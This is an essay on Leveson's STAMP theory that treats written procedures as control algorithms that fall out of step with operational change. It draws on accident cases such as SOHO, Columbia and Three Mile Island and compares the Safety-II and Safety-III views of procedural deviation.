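# Written procedures as control algorithms that fall behind operational change

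## Why STAMP treats a written procedure as a control algorithm

A written procedure is a set of instructions for a piece of work, such as the order in which a crew shuts down a pump or the approvals a company requires before it ships a product. Organizations rely on procedures to keep dangerous work safe. But a procedure can become unsafe even if its wording stays the same, because the equipment, the people or the purpose of the work has changed since it was written. Refineries, airlines and hospitals have dealt with this problem for decades, and the same question now arises for AI developers' safety policies.

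STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of accidents that treats a written procedure as a control algorithm, the rule by which a controller chooses its actions. A controller is any person, organization or machine that acts on a process to keep it within safe limits. A thermostat's circuit, an autopilot's code and a hospital's medication protocol are all control algorithms, so an analyst can ask the same questions about each. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, published the theory in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and expanded it in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

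### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Traditional safety engineering explains an accident as a chain of failures, such as a stuck valve, a stopped backup pump and an operator's slip. STAMP treats these failures as one type of cause among several. Its basic concept is the safety constraint, a limit on a system's behaviour that must hold for the system to avoid losses. Accidents happen when interactions among people, machines and organizations violate a constraint, and the investigator must find out why nothing enforced it.

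Leveson illustrates this with an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water to the condenser that cooled the reaction. Its programmers had been instructed to make it leave every control where it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the flow of cooling water had only started to increase, so it stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

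Every component, including the software, worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the overheating. The system lacked a constraint that water must be flowing whenever catalyst is flowing. For the software, this means opening the water valve before the catalyst valve. If the instruction to freeze everything had been on a card in the control room and a person had followed it, the reactor would have overheated in the same way.

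In STAMP, a hierarchy called the safety control structure enforces the constraints. Legislatures constrain regulators, regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operators, and operators constrain machines or the software that runs them. Reports and measurements go back up the hierarchy. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, concludes that risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the constraints, whereas the usual definition combines the probability of failures with their severity.

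### One control loop

A thermostat is about the smallest complete example of control. The thing it acts on, a heated room, is the controlled process. Leveson takes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, writing in 1956, four conditions that any controller has to meet, and the thermostat meets all of them:

- It has a goal, the temperature someone has set.
- It has a means of action, the switch on the heater.
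- It has a model of the process. This is the process model, and here it holds little more than the current temperature, the set temperature and an assumption that heating makes the room warmer.
- It can observe the process through a temperature sensor. Information that returns in this way is feedback, and it keeps the process model up to date.

The control algorithm connects the process model to the action. A thermostat's algorithm, for example, switches the heating on below the set temperature and off when the room reaches it. Slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* show the algorithm and the process model as separate boxes inside the controller, and this separation is important.

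A person can take the thermostat's place. Suppose a caretaker heats a village hall with an old gas heater and follows a card on the wall: light the heater at five, keep the doors shut, and turn the heater off when the thermometer reaches twenty degrees. The caretaker has a goal, a way to act, a mental model of the hall and a thermometer, and the card is the control algorithm. One summer the village replaces the draughty windows with sealed ones, so fumes that used to leak out now collect in the room. The caretaker still follows the card exactly and the thermometer is still accurate, but the procedure is now dangerous. It was safe only because the old windows leaked, and nobody had written that down.

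In classifying the causes of accidents, Leveson defines algorithms to include both what engineers design for hardware and "the procedures that human controllers use". The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, defines the control algorithm as whatever specifies how a controller selects its actions, given its process model, earlier inputs and outputs, and other factors. According to the handbook, a person's control algorithm is also called decision-making, and training, procedures and past experience can all shape it.

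### How a control algorithm becomes inadequate

The 2004 article numbers and classifies the flaws that lead to hazards, following the order of the control loop. The controller may issue inadequate commands, something may go wrong in carrying them out, or the feedback may be missing or wrong. Item 1.2 covers inadequate commands when engineers have already identified the hazard. Leveson divides it roughly as follows.

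| Item | What is wrong | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1 | The control algorithm does not enforce the constraints | Flaws at its creation; a change in the process with no matching change in the algorithm; incorrect modification or adaptation |
| 1.2.2 | The process model is inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect | Flaws at its creation; flaws in updating it; delays and measurement errors that the design ignores |
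| 1.2.3 | Several controllers or decision makers coordinate badly | Unclear boundaries between them, or overlapping control of one process |

A control algorithm can be wrong from the start. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's brake control unit that behaves abnormally and shows the crew a fault indication. The crew should switch the unit off but does not, because the operating procedure never included that step for that indication.

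People can also introduce flaws into an algorithm by changing it. Maintainers make errors when they modify software, and operators sometimes adapt their routines in ways that turn out badly. The Space Shuttle programme is an organizational example. Its engineers had identified the hazard of foam damaging the thermal surfaces during design, but Leveson recounts that over the years before the loss of *Columbia*, the programme dropped its process for updating the hazard analyses after in-flight anomalies. The standard required a new review only for a new or changed design.

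A change in the process can make a procedure unsafe even if the procedure stays the same. Engineers analysed the hazards of implanted pacemakers on the assumption that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Later, doctors began to use pacemakers in children. Even if the device and its instructions had not changed, the assumptions behind the safety analysis would no longer have held.

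Leveson calls this asynchronous evolution, a term from Jacques Leplat, a French researcher on work and accidents. It means that one part of a system changes without the related changes that other parts need. The change may be deliberate, made by designers who worked carefully on their own subsystem but neglected its effects elsewhere, or a part may deteriorate. The part left behind may be a procedure, software, a radio or somebody's understanding. The label appears twice in the 2004 classification, under item 1.2.1 for algorithms that miss a change in the process and under item 1.2.2 for process models that nobody has updated properly. An outdated procedure, meaning a written rule whose assumptions about the controlled process no longer hold, is therefore only one case of asynchronous evolution.

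### An outdated rule and a mistaken belief

Outdated algorithms and wrong process models can lead to similar accidents but need different repairs. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left its mooring at Zeebrugge in 1987, its captain thought the car deck doors were shut. They were open, and the ship capsized. The captain's process model was wrong, but the rule that a ferry sails with its doors closed was not outdated.

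One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine a controller who always knows the true state of the process and still applies the rule. A captain who knew about the doors would have stayed in port, so the ferry's captain lacked information, and the obvious remedy is better feedback to the bridge. A doctor programming a child's pacemaker can already see that the patient is a child, so better feedback adds little, and someone has to go back to the instructions and the analysis behind them. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) has separate templates for the two situations, one for scenarios in which the controller "incorrectly believes" something and another for scenarios in which the algorithm fails to enforce a requirement.

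An accident can involve both an outdated control algorithm and a wrong process model. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4, but its engineers kept the older rocket's inertial reference software, which tracks the rocket's motion. One of the software's assumptions no longer held, so its algorithm was outdated, and Leveson lists this as a case of asynchronous evolution. The software then sent an error message, which the attitude control software processed as data about the rocket's orientation. This gave the attitude control software a wrong process model, and it issued an unsafe steering command. The rocket was destroyed shortly after launch.

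The concepts also overlap somewhat, because Leveson's process model includes the ways the process can change and the required relations among its variables, as well as its current state. The caretaker who still thinks the hall airs itself has a wrong process model as well as an outdated card, and both became wrong when the new windows were installed. How many accidents fall into each category will therefore depend partly on the analyst. Leveson thinks accidents most often come from mismatches between the process model and the actual state of the process, but the book offers this as a generalization, without counts. The classification shows where flaws can occur in a control loop, but it is not evidence that outdated procedures are a leading cause of accidents.

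### Why the text is usually behind

A diagram in the book's section on the role of operators in accidents shows how the designer's model of a plant, the operator's model of it, and the actual system relate.

The designer models the plant before it exists, using ideals and averages. For example, a designer may assume an average closing time for a valve, but the closing times of real valves vary because of differences in manufacture. The work instructions and training are based on this idealized model. The actual system differs from the model as soon as it is built, and differs more as it ages and people alter it. Operators form their own model partly from formal training, which reflects the designer's model, and partly from daily experience of the plant. They keep testing their model against the real system, much as drivers try the brakes of a rental car before taking it on a highway.

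A written procedure is therefore based on a model of the plant made before the plant existed, but the people who use it work on the plant as it is today. Organizations periodically revise their procedures, work instructions and training, but "there is necessarily always a time lag", according to Leveson. Every control loop has delays, because sensors take readings at intervals, commands take time to reach the equipment, and the equipment takes time to respond. Delays are longer higher up the safety control structure, where standards can take years to develop or change and so lag behind current technology and practice. A common solution is to let the lower levels, which learn of changes sooner, add to or modify the rules they receive from above.

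The phrase "necessarily always" fits unplanned changes better than planned ones. Wear, shifting habits and new uses that nobody planned become visible only once they are under way, so the written procedure can catch up only afterwards. When a company plans a change, it can in principle write the new procedure before operation begins and avoid any lag, but companies neglect to do this. Leveson complains that they too often skip their own procedures for reviewing planned changes, such as the move from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5, or apply them without rigour.

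### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A program does what its text specifies until someone edits it, but Leveson acknowledges that people do not work this way. The book credits Thomas with the observation that automated controllers have basically static algorithms, which engineers may update occasionally, while people change theirs in response to feedback and new goals. In the cruise control example, a designer might set the throttle in proportion to the gap between the car's actual and desired speeds, relying on a model of the car's weight, its engine and typical roads. A human driver doing the same job drives differently on ice, when late, and after a year in the same car.

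Leveson's wording in fact slides between two meanings. Having counted the procedures that people use as control algorithms, Leveson goes on within a few lines to list the procedures that operators receive as one influence on their control algorithms, beside initial training, feedback and experimentation. Treating the document as one influence among several is the more accurate account. A form of industrial protest shows why. Workers who want to put pressure on management without striking sometimes "work to rule", following the written instructions to the letter, and productivity can collapse. If the text were the whole algorithm, working to rule would look like any other Tuesday. (Researchers on resilience call the two things work-as-imagined and work-as-done.)

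In the safety control structure, a procedure is also an output of the managers, who issue it as a command to the level below, and an input to the operators. Leveson classifies the incomplete radio instructions to the fighter pilots who shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994 under unsafe inputs rather than algorithms. An analyst who looks only at the operators' control loop can therefore miss the managers who issued the procedure and should have revised it.

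Operators, unlike software, can depart from their instructions, so an outdated procedure need not produce an unsafe act. When operators understand the plant better than its designer did, they will depart from the procedure, and everyone regards them as doing their job. When they understand it less well, they tend to get the blame, even if their understanding was reasonable given what they knew. Following a procedure can also be unsafe. One of the major mistakes of the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979, was to follow the procedures that the utility had given them. Unlike installing a software patch, publishing a corrected procedure does not by itself change what operators do. In 1998 controllers lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun, and one factor was that nobody had told the operators about a functional change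 in the procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes.

The comparison holds best where organizations want people to follow instructions exactly, as a program does, and most clearly in standard emergency responses. Operators may have orders to sound the evacuation alarm whenever an indicator reaches a certain level, because an individual in a crisis often lacks the wider information needed to improvise safely. If that level is out of date, there is little to stop operators from taking the wrong action. The same is probably true of approval rules that staff apply at a distance from the work, based on reports.

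Comparing a procedure to a control algorithm is useful even where the likeness is loose. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, an article about healthcare, counts procedures, protocols and policies among the things that people engineer, whether or not anyone calls it engineering. An engineered thing can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe in a new setting, and a procedure that serves a hospital well in normal conditions may cause harm in a pandemic. A compliance audit can therefore show whether staff follow a procedure, but not whether following it still enforces the safety constraint. With human controllers, this second problem can stay hidden, because experienced operators may work around an outdated step for years and the people responsible for the text may never hear of it.

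## How written rules differ from the work people do

The people who write a procedure are seldom there when others carry it out. Safety researchers call the writers' idea of the job work-as-imagined, and the job as it actually happens work-as-done. The terms became common through resilience engineering, which studies how people keep systems working when conditions change, but the idea is older. Erik Hollnagel's *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017) traces it to the French ergonomists Ombredane and Faverge, who published a book on the analysis of work in 1955. Early ergonomists separated *le travail prescrit* (prescribed work) from *le travail réalisé* (work carried out) and held that an analyst has to study both.

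### Imagined, prescribed, disclosed and done

Hollnagel, one of the founders of resilience engineering, defines work-as-imagined as the assumptions, explicit or implicit, that people have about how they or others should do a job. Work-as-done is how someone actually does it, in one case or as a routine. Managers imagine work, and so does a mechanic who plans the day over breakfast. When the mechanic's plan fails, the mechanic soon notices and changes either the plan or the job. Someone who writes a procedure works in another place, at another time and with partly obsolete information, and gets no such correction.

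Any description of how work is done also depends on assumptions about the conditions, such as the right tools, enough time and a plant in the expected state. Hollnagel calls these assumed conditions the world-as-imagined. Makers of computer chips and medicines can keep conditions close to what was assumed, at considerable cost, but airlines and most other industries cannot. Hollnagel concludes that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle. His argument is convincing for a whole job, but it doesn't rule out prescribing a particular step. The chemical reactor in England needed exactly one such step, which was to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

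Steven Shorrock, an ergonomist, makes a finer division, into four overlapping but distinct varieties of work: work-as-imagined, work-as-prescribed, work-as-disclosed and work-as-done (quoted in the Hodges' Model blog post *Fallacies of Work as Imagined*, 2019). Suppose an airline's maintenance manager believes that mechanics tighten every bolt with a torque wrench, as the manual requires and as the mechanics tell an auditor they do. On a cold night with one wrench between three people, they tighten half the bolts by feel. The manager's belief is work-as-imagined, the manual is work-as-prescribed, the answer to the auditor is work-as-disclosed, and what the mechanics do to the bolts is work-as-done. In *Proxies for work-as-done* (2020), Shorrock adds that people who try to understand or improve work almost never deal with the work itself, but with proxies for it, such as a manual or an interview.

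In STAMP's terms, work-as-prescribed is the written control algorithm that managers issue to the level below. Work-as-done is the control actions that operators take, which follow an algorithm made up partly of habit and custom. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) count shared values, along with policies and procedures, among the things that control behaviour, so the analysis should include a crew's unwritten way of doing a job. Work-as-imagined is a manager's process model of the operators' work, which is the process the manager controls. That model can be wrong, just as the ferry captain was wrong about the doors. Work-as-disclosed is the feedback that should correct the model, but people who expect punishment for a deviation have good reason not to report it.

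### Two gaps, four combinations

A written rule is outdated when it no longer matches the process it governs. When people do something other than what the rule says, that is a deviation, whether or not it is unsafe. An observer can find deviations by comparing the work with the rule, but needs to understand the hazard to tell whether the rule is outdated.

The two gaps are independent, so they can combine in four ways. The caretaker who heats the village hall with a gas heater can illustrate all four.

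| | The caretaker follows the card | The caretaker does something else |
|---|---|---|
| The card fits the hall (draughty windows) | The hall warms up and the fumes leak out | The caretaker leaves the heater on all night, a danger that the card would have prevented |
| The card no longer fits (sealed windows) | Fumes collect although the caretaker has done everything on the card | The caretaker gets a headache and props a door open; the hall is safe that evening, but the card is still wrong |

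Most safety campaigns address the top right-hand cell, where the rule is good and people ignore it. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes eleven landing approaches on which the aircraft was not yet stable and the crew broke a sound rule by omitting the spoken calls that should have drawn attention to the problem. Eight of the eleven were still unstable past the last point at which they should have been stable.

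The bottom right-hand cell is harder to recognize. Dulac and colleagues define reliability as doing what the specification requires, so they call an operator who breaks a rule to prevent an accident "unreliable but safe". Results look good in this cell, so the deviation is the only thing an auditor might notice. If management responds by insisting on compliance, it moves the work into the bottom left-hand cell, where people carry out an unsafe instruction correctly. Even without an audit, the safety of the hall depends on one person responding to a headache. A relief caretaker who has only the card will keep the doors shut.

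### Following a rule that does not fit

Three Mile Island is the standard example of a harmful instruction that people followed. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor, while a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system. Their instructions and training warned them against letting that tank fill, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The rule was sensible for a plant without a leak at that valve, but the operators also had a wrong process model.

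Swissair Flight 111 crashed into the sea near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. Sidney Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, retells the flight from a newspaper's reconstruction. The pilots noticed a burning smell and then smoke. The co-pilot, who was flying, wanted to descend quickly and start dumping fuel soon to reach a safe landing weight. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about the fuel. The fire spread until nobody could control the aircraft. In Dekker's reading, the checklists no longer matched what was happening on board.

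The Canadian accident investigators concluded that the fire spread too fast for the crew to have landed safely at Halifax, even if they had headed for the airport at the first smell. This weakens the case as evidence that following the checklists caused deaths. The case still shows that a crew can be partway through a checklist when its assumptions stop holding, with no way of knowing how much time is left.

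At Three Mile Island and on the Swissair flight, the rule stopped fitting within minutes because an emergency had put the process into a state that the rule's writers had not provided for. "Outdated" better describes a slower case that Leveson recounts in *Safety-III*. A hospital began to perform a new type of surgery that required a certain medication beforehand. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, without any harm, and nobody told the nurse that this had changed. The handoff conversation between physician and nurse before an operation had never included a question about the medication, and nobody saw a need to add one. The electronic record did not show who was responsible for giving it, everyone thought somebody else had, and no procedure required a check. Everyone followed the usual routine, and the medication was missed three times before investigators traced these causes.

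### Dekker's two models and the double bind

Dekker uses the two Swissair pilots to illustrate two models of how procedures produce safety. In Model 1, a procedure is the best-thought-out and therefore the safest way to do a job. Applying it only requires matching a situation to an instruction, and safety comes from people doing so. An organization that believes this invests in teaching the procedures and checking that people follow them. In Model 2, a procedure is one resource among several. It cannot cover every circumstance or determine when it applies, so safety comes from people with the skill to judge when and how to adapt it. An organization that believes this studies why practice differs from the written procedures.

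Model 1 is close to the idea of a procedure as software, and Dekker gives several arguments against it. One is that no airliner had a fully automatic landing checklist when Dekker wrote, although most of the items are mechanical, such as lowering the landing gear, and engineers could automate them. Approaches differ in timing and workload, and pilots have to fit the checklist into each one. Another is that supervisors misread the signatures of mechanics who service aircraft between flights. They take a signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, but the mechanic means that the job got done although a tool was missing or the aircraft had to leave in half an hour. Mechanics teach each other ways to work around such problems and write them down in unofficial notes, and their colleagues see these methods as a sign of expertise.

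Dekker also cites American aircraft carriers, whose crews write down little of their work and, he says, have a remarkable safety record. This argument is weaker. Dulac and colleagues point out that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities, and that researchers studied the carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft without much consequence.

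Dekker argues that when a situation no longer matches the procedure, the person on the spot is in a double bind. They may cause harm by following the text and be blamed for inflexibility, or cause harm by adapting badly, without full knowledge of the situation or the effects of the change, and be blamed for the violation. Stricter enforcement does not remove the bind, because it leads people to demand more evidence before they depart from the text, and a crew with a fire on board does not have time to collect it. Simply giving people more latitude leads to more adaptations that fail.

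Dekker's solution is to train people's judgement. One airline researcher proposed "controlled shedding", in which an airline decides in advance which tasks its pilots should drop first when they have too much to do. Dekker concedes that it is still unclear how best to teach people to adapt. The dilemma is also most severe in emergencies. But when a hospital introduces a new operation, people other than the nurse have weeks to change the handoff, and leaving the matter to the nurse's judgement would excuse them for not doing so.

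Researchers at Texas A&M University tested the two models against each other in a survey of workers. According to Mitchell's *Worker safety goes beyond human error*, workers who rated their procedures as better deviated less and had fewer incidents and near misses per year. The quality of the procedures predicted these outcomes better than any characteristic of the workers, including experience and attitude to compliance. More experienced workers deviated more. These findings support Model 2, though the same workers rated the procedures and reported the incidents, so an accident may have lowered a worker's rating. The researchers want organizations to use both models together.

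### How often people deviate

Accident reports are a poor guide to how common deviations from procedure are. Investigators examine the work that preceded an accident, find deviations and list them among the causes. Dekker objects that the same deviations may be just as frequent on days when nothing happens, so a study of accidents alone cannot show that they matter. Field studies of ordinary work provide the missing comparison.

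The NASA study by Dismukes and Berman is the most detailed of these for aviation. Berman sat in the cockpit on 60 normal flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from the flight manuals, however small. He counted 899, or about 15 a flight, of which 391 were in monitoring, 314 in the primary procedures for flying the aircraft and 194 in the use of checklists. A minority of the flights accounted for a disproportionate share of the deviations. Crews on their first flight together deviated more than others.

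The pilots caught or discussed only 18 per cent of the deviations. Captains caught about 28 per cent of the other pilot's deviations when monitoring, while first officers caught 12 per cent. Dismukes and Berman classified the consequences for 31 of the flights. They found that 89 per cent of deviations had no discernible effect beyond a small loss of protection, 2 per cent led to further deviations, and 9 per cent put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or too little clearance from the ground. The figures support both sides of the argument about deviation, since most deviations had little effect but the rest produced 45 undesired states in 31 ordinary flights.

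Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026), in *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, used hard-hat cameras to record fourteen experienced operators loading chemicals into railway cars and trucks at a petrochemical plant in the southern United States. Three coders compared the footage, which covered 1,422 steps from 40 procedures, with the written text. The operators departed from the text in 32.9 per cent of steps, though they completed every task. They did about 15 per cent of all steps in a different order and about 10 per cent by another method, and about 8 per cent involved an omission or an addition.

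The coders initially agreed on only three-quarters of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. The operators knew the camera was on, which may have made them more careful than usual. A more important limit is that completing a task is weak evidence of safety when the accident in question might happen once in ten thousand loadings.

The deviation rates from the cockpit and the chemical plant are hard to compare because the studies counted in different units. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on probably well under one per cent of the occasions on which they could have, but they counted occasions finely. One airline's checklists contained 197 items, and a pilot could get each item wrong in several ways. Ashraf and colleagues counted whole steps, and counted a step performed early as a difference. Rates of a third and under one per cent could therefore describe about equally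 disciplined workers.

In *The realities of procedure deviance*, Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people who used procedures every day at one site of an international chemical company, and 13 administrators across several of its sites who reviewed procedures or managed the work around them. They asked both groups what percentage of the time users deviate from procedures. Users' answers averaged 30.8 per cent and administrators' averaged 19.8 per cent. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent in both groups, and with so few people and such scattered answers, the eleven-point difference could easily be chance.

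Three administrators had based their estimates on the company's internal error reports, and those estimates averaged 5 per cent. Three people is a small sample, but a low figure makes sense because an error report records a deviation only if somebody noticed it and thought it worth reporting. Five administrators but no users mentioned unintentional mistakes as a cause. Seven users said that their workmates or trainers shaped how they deviated, which no administrator mentioned. In STAMP's terms, the managers had a poor process model of the work because they depended on feedback that left most of it out.

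### Whether to learn from variation or set limits to it

These studies do not settle what an organization should do when a third of steps differ from the written procedure, and Hollnagel and Leveson have given competing answers. Hollnagel contrasts Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, with Safety-II, which aims for as many as possible to go right. In Safety-II, he argues, variation in how people work is inevitable, and it is useful because things go right when people adjust to conditions. He therefore wants investigators to begin by finding out how the work normally succeeds, and managers to watch the work in person and treat differences between imagined and actual work as information.

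In 2020 Leveson called Safety-II "a giant step backward" and proposed an alternative named Safety-III, which is essentially the approach behind STAMP. Leveson objected partly on historical grounds, arguing that Safety-I is a straw man because engineers have worked to prevent accidents in advance for at least 70 years and no one Leveson knew believed that a designer could foresee everything. Whether Hollnagel described other engineers fairly matters less for procedures than Leveson's remaining objections.

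"Going right" is too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota and release more toxic waste in the same week, so that more things go right and more go wrong. Leveson begins instead with the losses the people concerned want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In this approach, variation matters only when it takes the system outside safe limits.

Leveson's deeper objection to learning from success is that accidents are rare, so someone who skips a step a hundred times without harm learns that skipping it is safe, which may be true only of the conditions met so far. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated hundreds of patients before a design flaw, together with a change in how operators used it, led to massive overdoses. Leveson cites the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that the search for efficiency moves people towards the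 boundary of safe behaviour, and adds that they usually find the boundary only by crossing it. A study that records only successful work could end up endorsing the habits that lead to an accident.

Leveson also objects that Safety-II puts too much responsibility on front-line workers. They can adapt only if the system lets them detect a problem in time and gives them a means of acting on it. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the basement that held the electrical equipment they needed. Leveson defines resilience as a property of the whole system, including its equipment and management.

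Leveson and Hollnagel agree about procedures more than the tone of their dispute suggests, and neither expects blame to improve anything. Leveson writes that safety engineers count on operators not to follow a procedure blindly when it is unsafe. Hollnagel rejects forcing the work to match the text. He also rejects simply rewriting the text to match the work, because conditions keep changing. He aims to keep variation "within acceptable limits", a phrase that would fit easily in a STAMP textbook.

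Hollnagel and Leveson differ about how firm some rules should be. Hollnagel has argued that organizations cannot prevent failures by constraining variation, because this would also constrain the good outcomes. Leveson replies with the example of the rule that cockpit doors stay locked. The rule has a known risk. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. The rule is still worth having, because attempts to break into cockpits are a more likely danger, and airlines now give crews a code that opens the door from outside. Leveson also defends emergency procedures for pilots, who may have twenty seconds to act and cannot work out a response from first principles. These examples are persuasive for a small number of critical rules, but they do not show that the 30 or 40 steps for filling a railway car should all be as firm.

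Leveson derives the limits from a hazard analysis. Hollnagel calls for acceptable limits in his 2017 article but doesn't explain how to find them. This omission is the weakest point of Safety-II as a guide to writing rules.

The resilience side's best reply is that a hazard analysis can also go out of date. It depends on assumptions about how people work, and an organization that examines only accidents and incidents will learn that an assumption has failed when somebody gets hurt. Leveson accepts much of this, since Safety-III includes oversight during operations to check that the assumptions behind the design still hold. That oversight has to include watching ordinary, successful work. The NASA figures also suggest that an investigator who does not know how often crews deviate on normal flights will probably overrate the importance of deviations found before a crash.

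Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that Safety-II lacks evidence and practical tools, and they offer a method that organizations could use. They sort deviations by purpose into routine ones ("that's how we do it"), efficiency adaptations meant to save time, and those that add a check. They suggest that when many workers make the same routine change, the procedure may be out of date. They have not yet shown that this works in practice. The sorting also has a weakness, because their definition of an efficiency adaptation includes maintaining safety, but the evidence for putting a deviation in that category is mostly how experts and workers explained it.

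In video from the plant, two operators did steps out of order, each for a sensible reason. One inspected the bottom of a railway car before starting to load it, because the hatches there are sometimes broken and an early check catches the problem before dirt or water can contaminate the product. The other inspected the next car in line while a bag was filling, to make use of the time. That reason does not show that the habit is safe, which depends on what can go wrong during filling and whether anyone else is watching the bag.

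## How operations move away from the rules

The operator who inspects the next railway car while a bag fills has made a small change alone. Larger changes happen when managers replace equipment, customers put a product to new uses, or engineers edit one procedure without checking the others that depend on it. In all these cases, a rule that was sound when written can stop enforcing its safety constraint. The cases differ in who knows about the change and what is left out of date.

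| Route | What changes | Who knows | What nobody updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned change | Equipment, staff or organization | The managers who decided on it | The hazard analysis and the rules based on it |
| New users or surroundings | The people who use a system, or the place where it operates | People on the spot | The designers' assumptions |
| Unannounced edit | One procedure | The team that edited it | Other teams' understanding of it |
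| Gradual adaptation | Daily practice, a little at a time | Each worker knows a part | The written rule, and other rules that rely on it |
| Standing waiver | A temporary exception becomes permanent | The managers who renew it | The reasons for granting it |

### Planned changes

In 1974 the operators of a chemical plant at Flixborough in England removed a cracked reactor for repair and put a temporary pipe in its place. Everyone at the plant could see the pipe, but nobody had done a proper hazard analysis to check whether the existing way of running the plant would still keep the chemicals inside, and the plant exploded. According to Leveson, the crack itself came from an earlier change to the process.

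A planned change can be purely organizational. When the Canadian province of Ontario privatized the government laboratory that tested drinking water, it did not consider how the Ministry of the Environment would get the results. This put at risk the constraint that someone with the power to act must hear about contaminated water in time. Bacteria later got into the public water supply in the town of Walkerton.

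Examining a change beforehand doesn't help much unless someone acts on the result. Before the loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA's contractor Boeing moved the job of estimating debris damage from its engineers in California to an office in Houston. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the Shuttle programme had predicted in October 2002 that the move would increase risk until the end of 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA and its main Shuttle contractor wrote a transition plan but did not fully carry it out.

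*Columbia*'s last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from the old team. They used a computer model called Crater to judge the effect of a piece of foam about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The procedure for assessing a strike depended on people who knew when the model did not apply, but those people were still in California and nobody asked them.

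### New users and new surroundings

Doctors who began using pacemakers in children knew about the change, but their ordinary work gave them no occasion to tell the engineers that patients now included active young children. The engineers' hazard analysis had assumed inactive adults, so any safety limit that depended on the patient keeping still was no longer justified. Leveson does not link the example to an accident, but it is useful because it shows how rules can go out of date without anyone being careless. These did so only because doctors had found more people the device could help.

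An operation's surroundings can also change. Leveson's worked example of an accident analysis concerns Citichem, a chemical plant next to the town of Oakbridge. As the town grew, officials who had never seen an accident there let developers build on land where building had been restricted. The roads, hospitals and firefighting equipment on which the emergency plan relied were no longer sufficient, which broke the constraint that people nearby must be able to escape or get treatment. The officials knew about the houses and people at the plant knew about the chemicals, but they communicated poorly and nobody connected the two facts.

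This kind of drift is easier to notice if the assumptions are written down. TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision, has to protect aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. Its designers recorded that these figures came from the performance of aircraft at the time and the minimum distances between them. If aviation authorities want to let aircraft fly closer together, an analyst can use that record to find which parts of the safety analysis need redoing.

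### The change that one team kept to itself

Leveson cites the SOHO spacecraft as a case where nobody told the operators about a change to a procedure. The joint investigation board, NASA/ESA (1998), instead reported that the operations team made the change and told nobody outside the team.

SOHO had three gyroscopes for measuring its roll. They wear out, so the team wanted to run them less. One of them, gyro A, also controlled the roll in the spacecraft's safe mode, an automatic fallback for emergencies. Anyone who stopped gyro A therefore had to enable a software function that would restart it if the safe mode began. The existing procedure for stopping the gyros included this step, and an engineer from the spacecraft's manufacturer had reminded the team of the requirement by e-mail.

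In February 1997 the team gave a different procedure, A_CONFIG_N, an option to stop gyro A. Until then the procedure had only reconfigured the gyros after calibration. The person who wrote the change did not know the system well enough and left out the restart function. The procedure kept its old name and the change request was an internal document, so anyone outside the team who read a script for the day's operations would see only familiar procedure names.

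The new option caused no trouble for more than a year because the team didn't use it when calibrating the gyros in April and September 1997. SOHO entered its safe mode four times before June 1998 and the team recovered it each time, but NASA (2013) points out that the modified code was not in use then. The recoveries made the team more confident, although they were evidence only about the old procedure.

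On 24 June 1998 a scheduling problem led the team to compress its work, and the script called for the new option. Another error left gyro B reporting a roll rate twenty times too high, which triggered the safe mode. The team corrected gyro B but did not notice that gyro A was not spinning. Thrusters then began to spin the spacecraft in response to false data from gyro A. Gyro B showed the roll correctly, but the team decided it was faulty and switched it off. They lost contact with the spacecraft shortly after midnight.

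The bad edit was only one cause of the accident. The recovery script included a step to confirm that gyro A was spinning, which the operators skipped. Checking at any time over a period of more than five hours would have saved the situation. The edited procedure was faulty from its first day rather than outdated, but the edit left everyone else with an outdated idea of what A_CONFIG_N did.

### Pressure towards the boundary

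Gradual adaptation usually has no specific date, unlike the temporary pipe at Flixborough or the edit to A_CONFIG_N. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) describes how a system can reach a state in which almost any slight error leads to a major loss, without anyone having decided to put it in that state.

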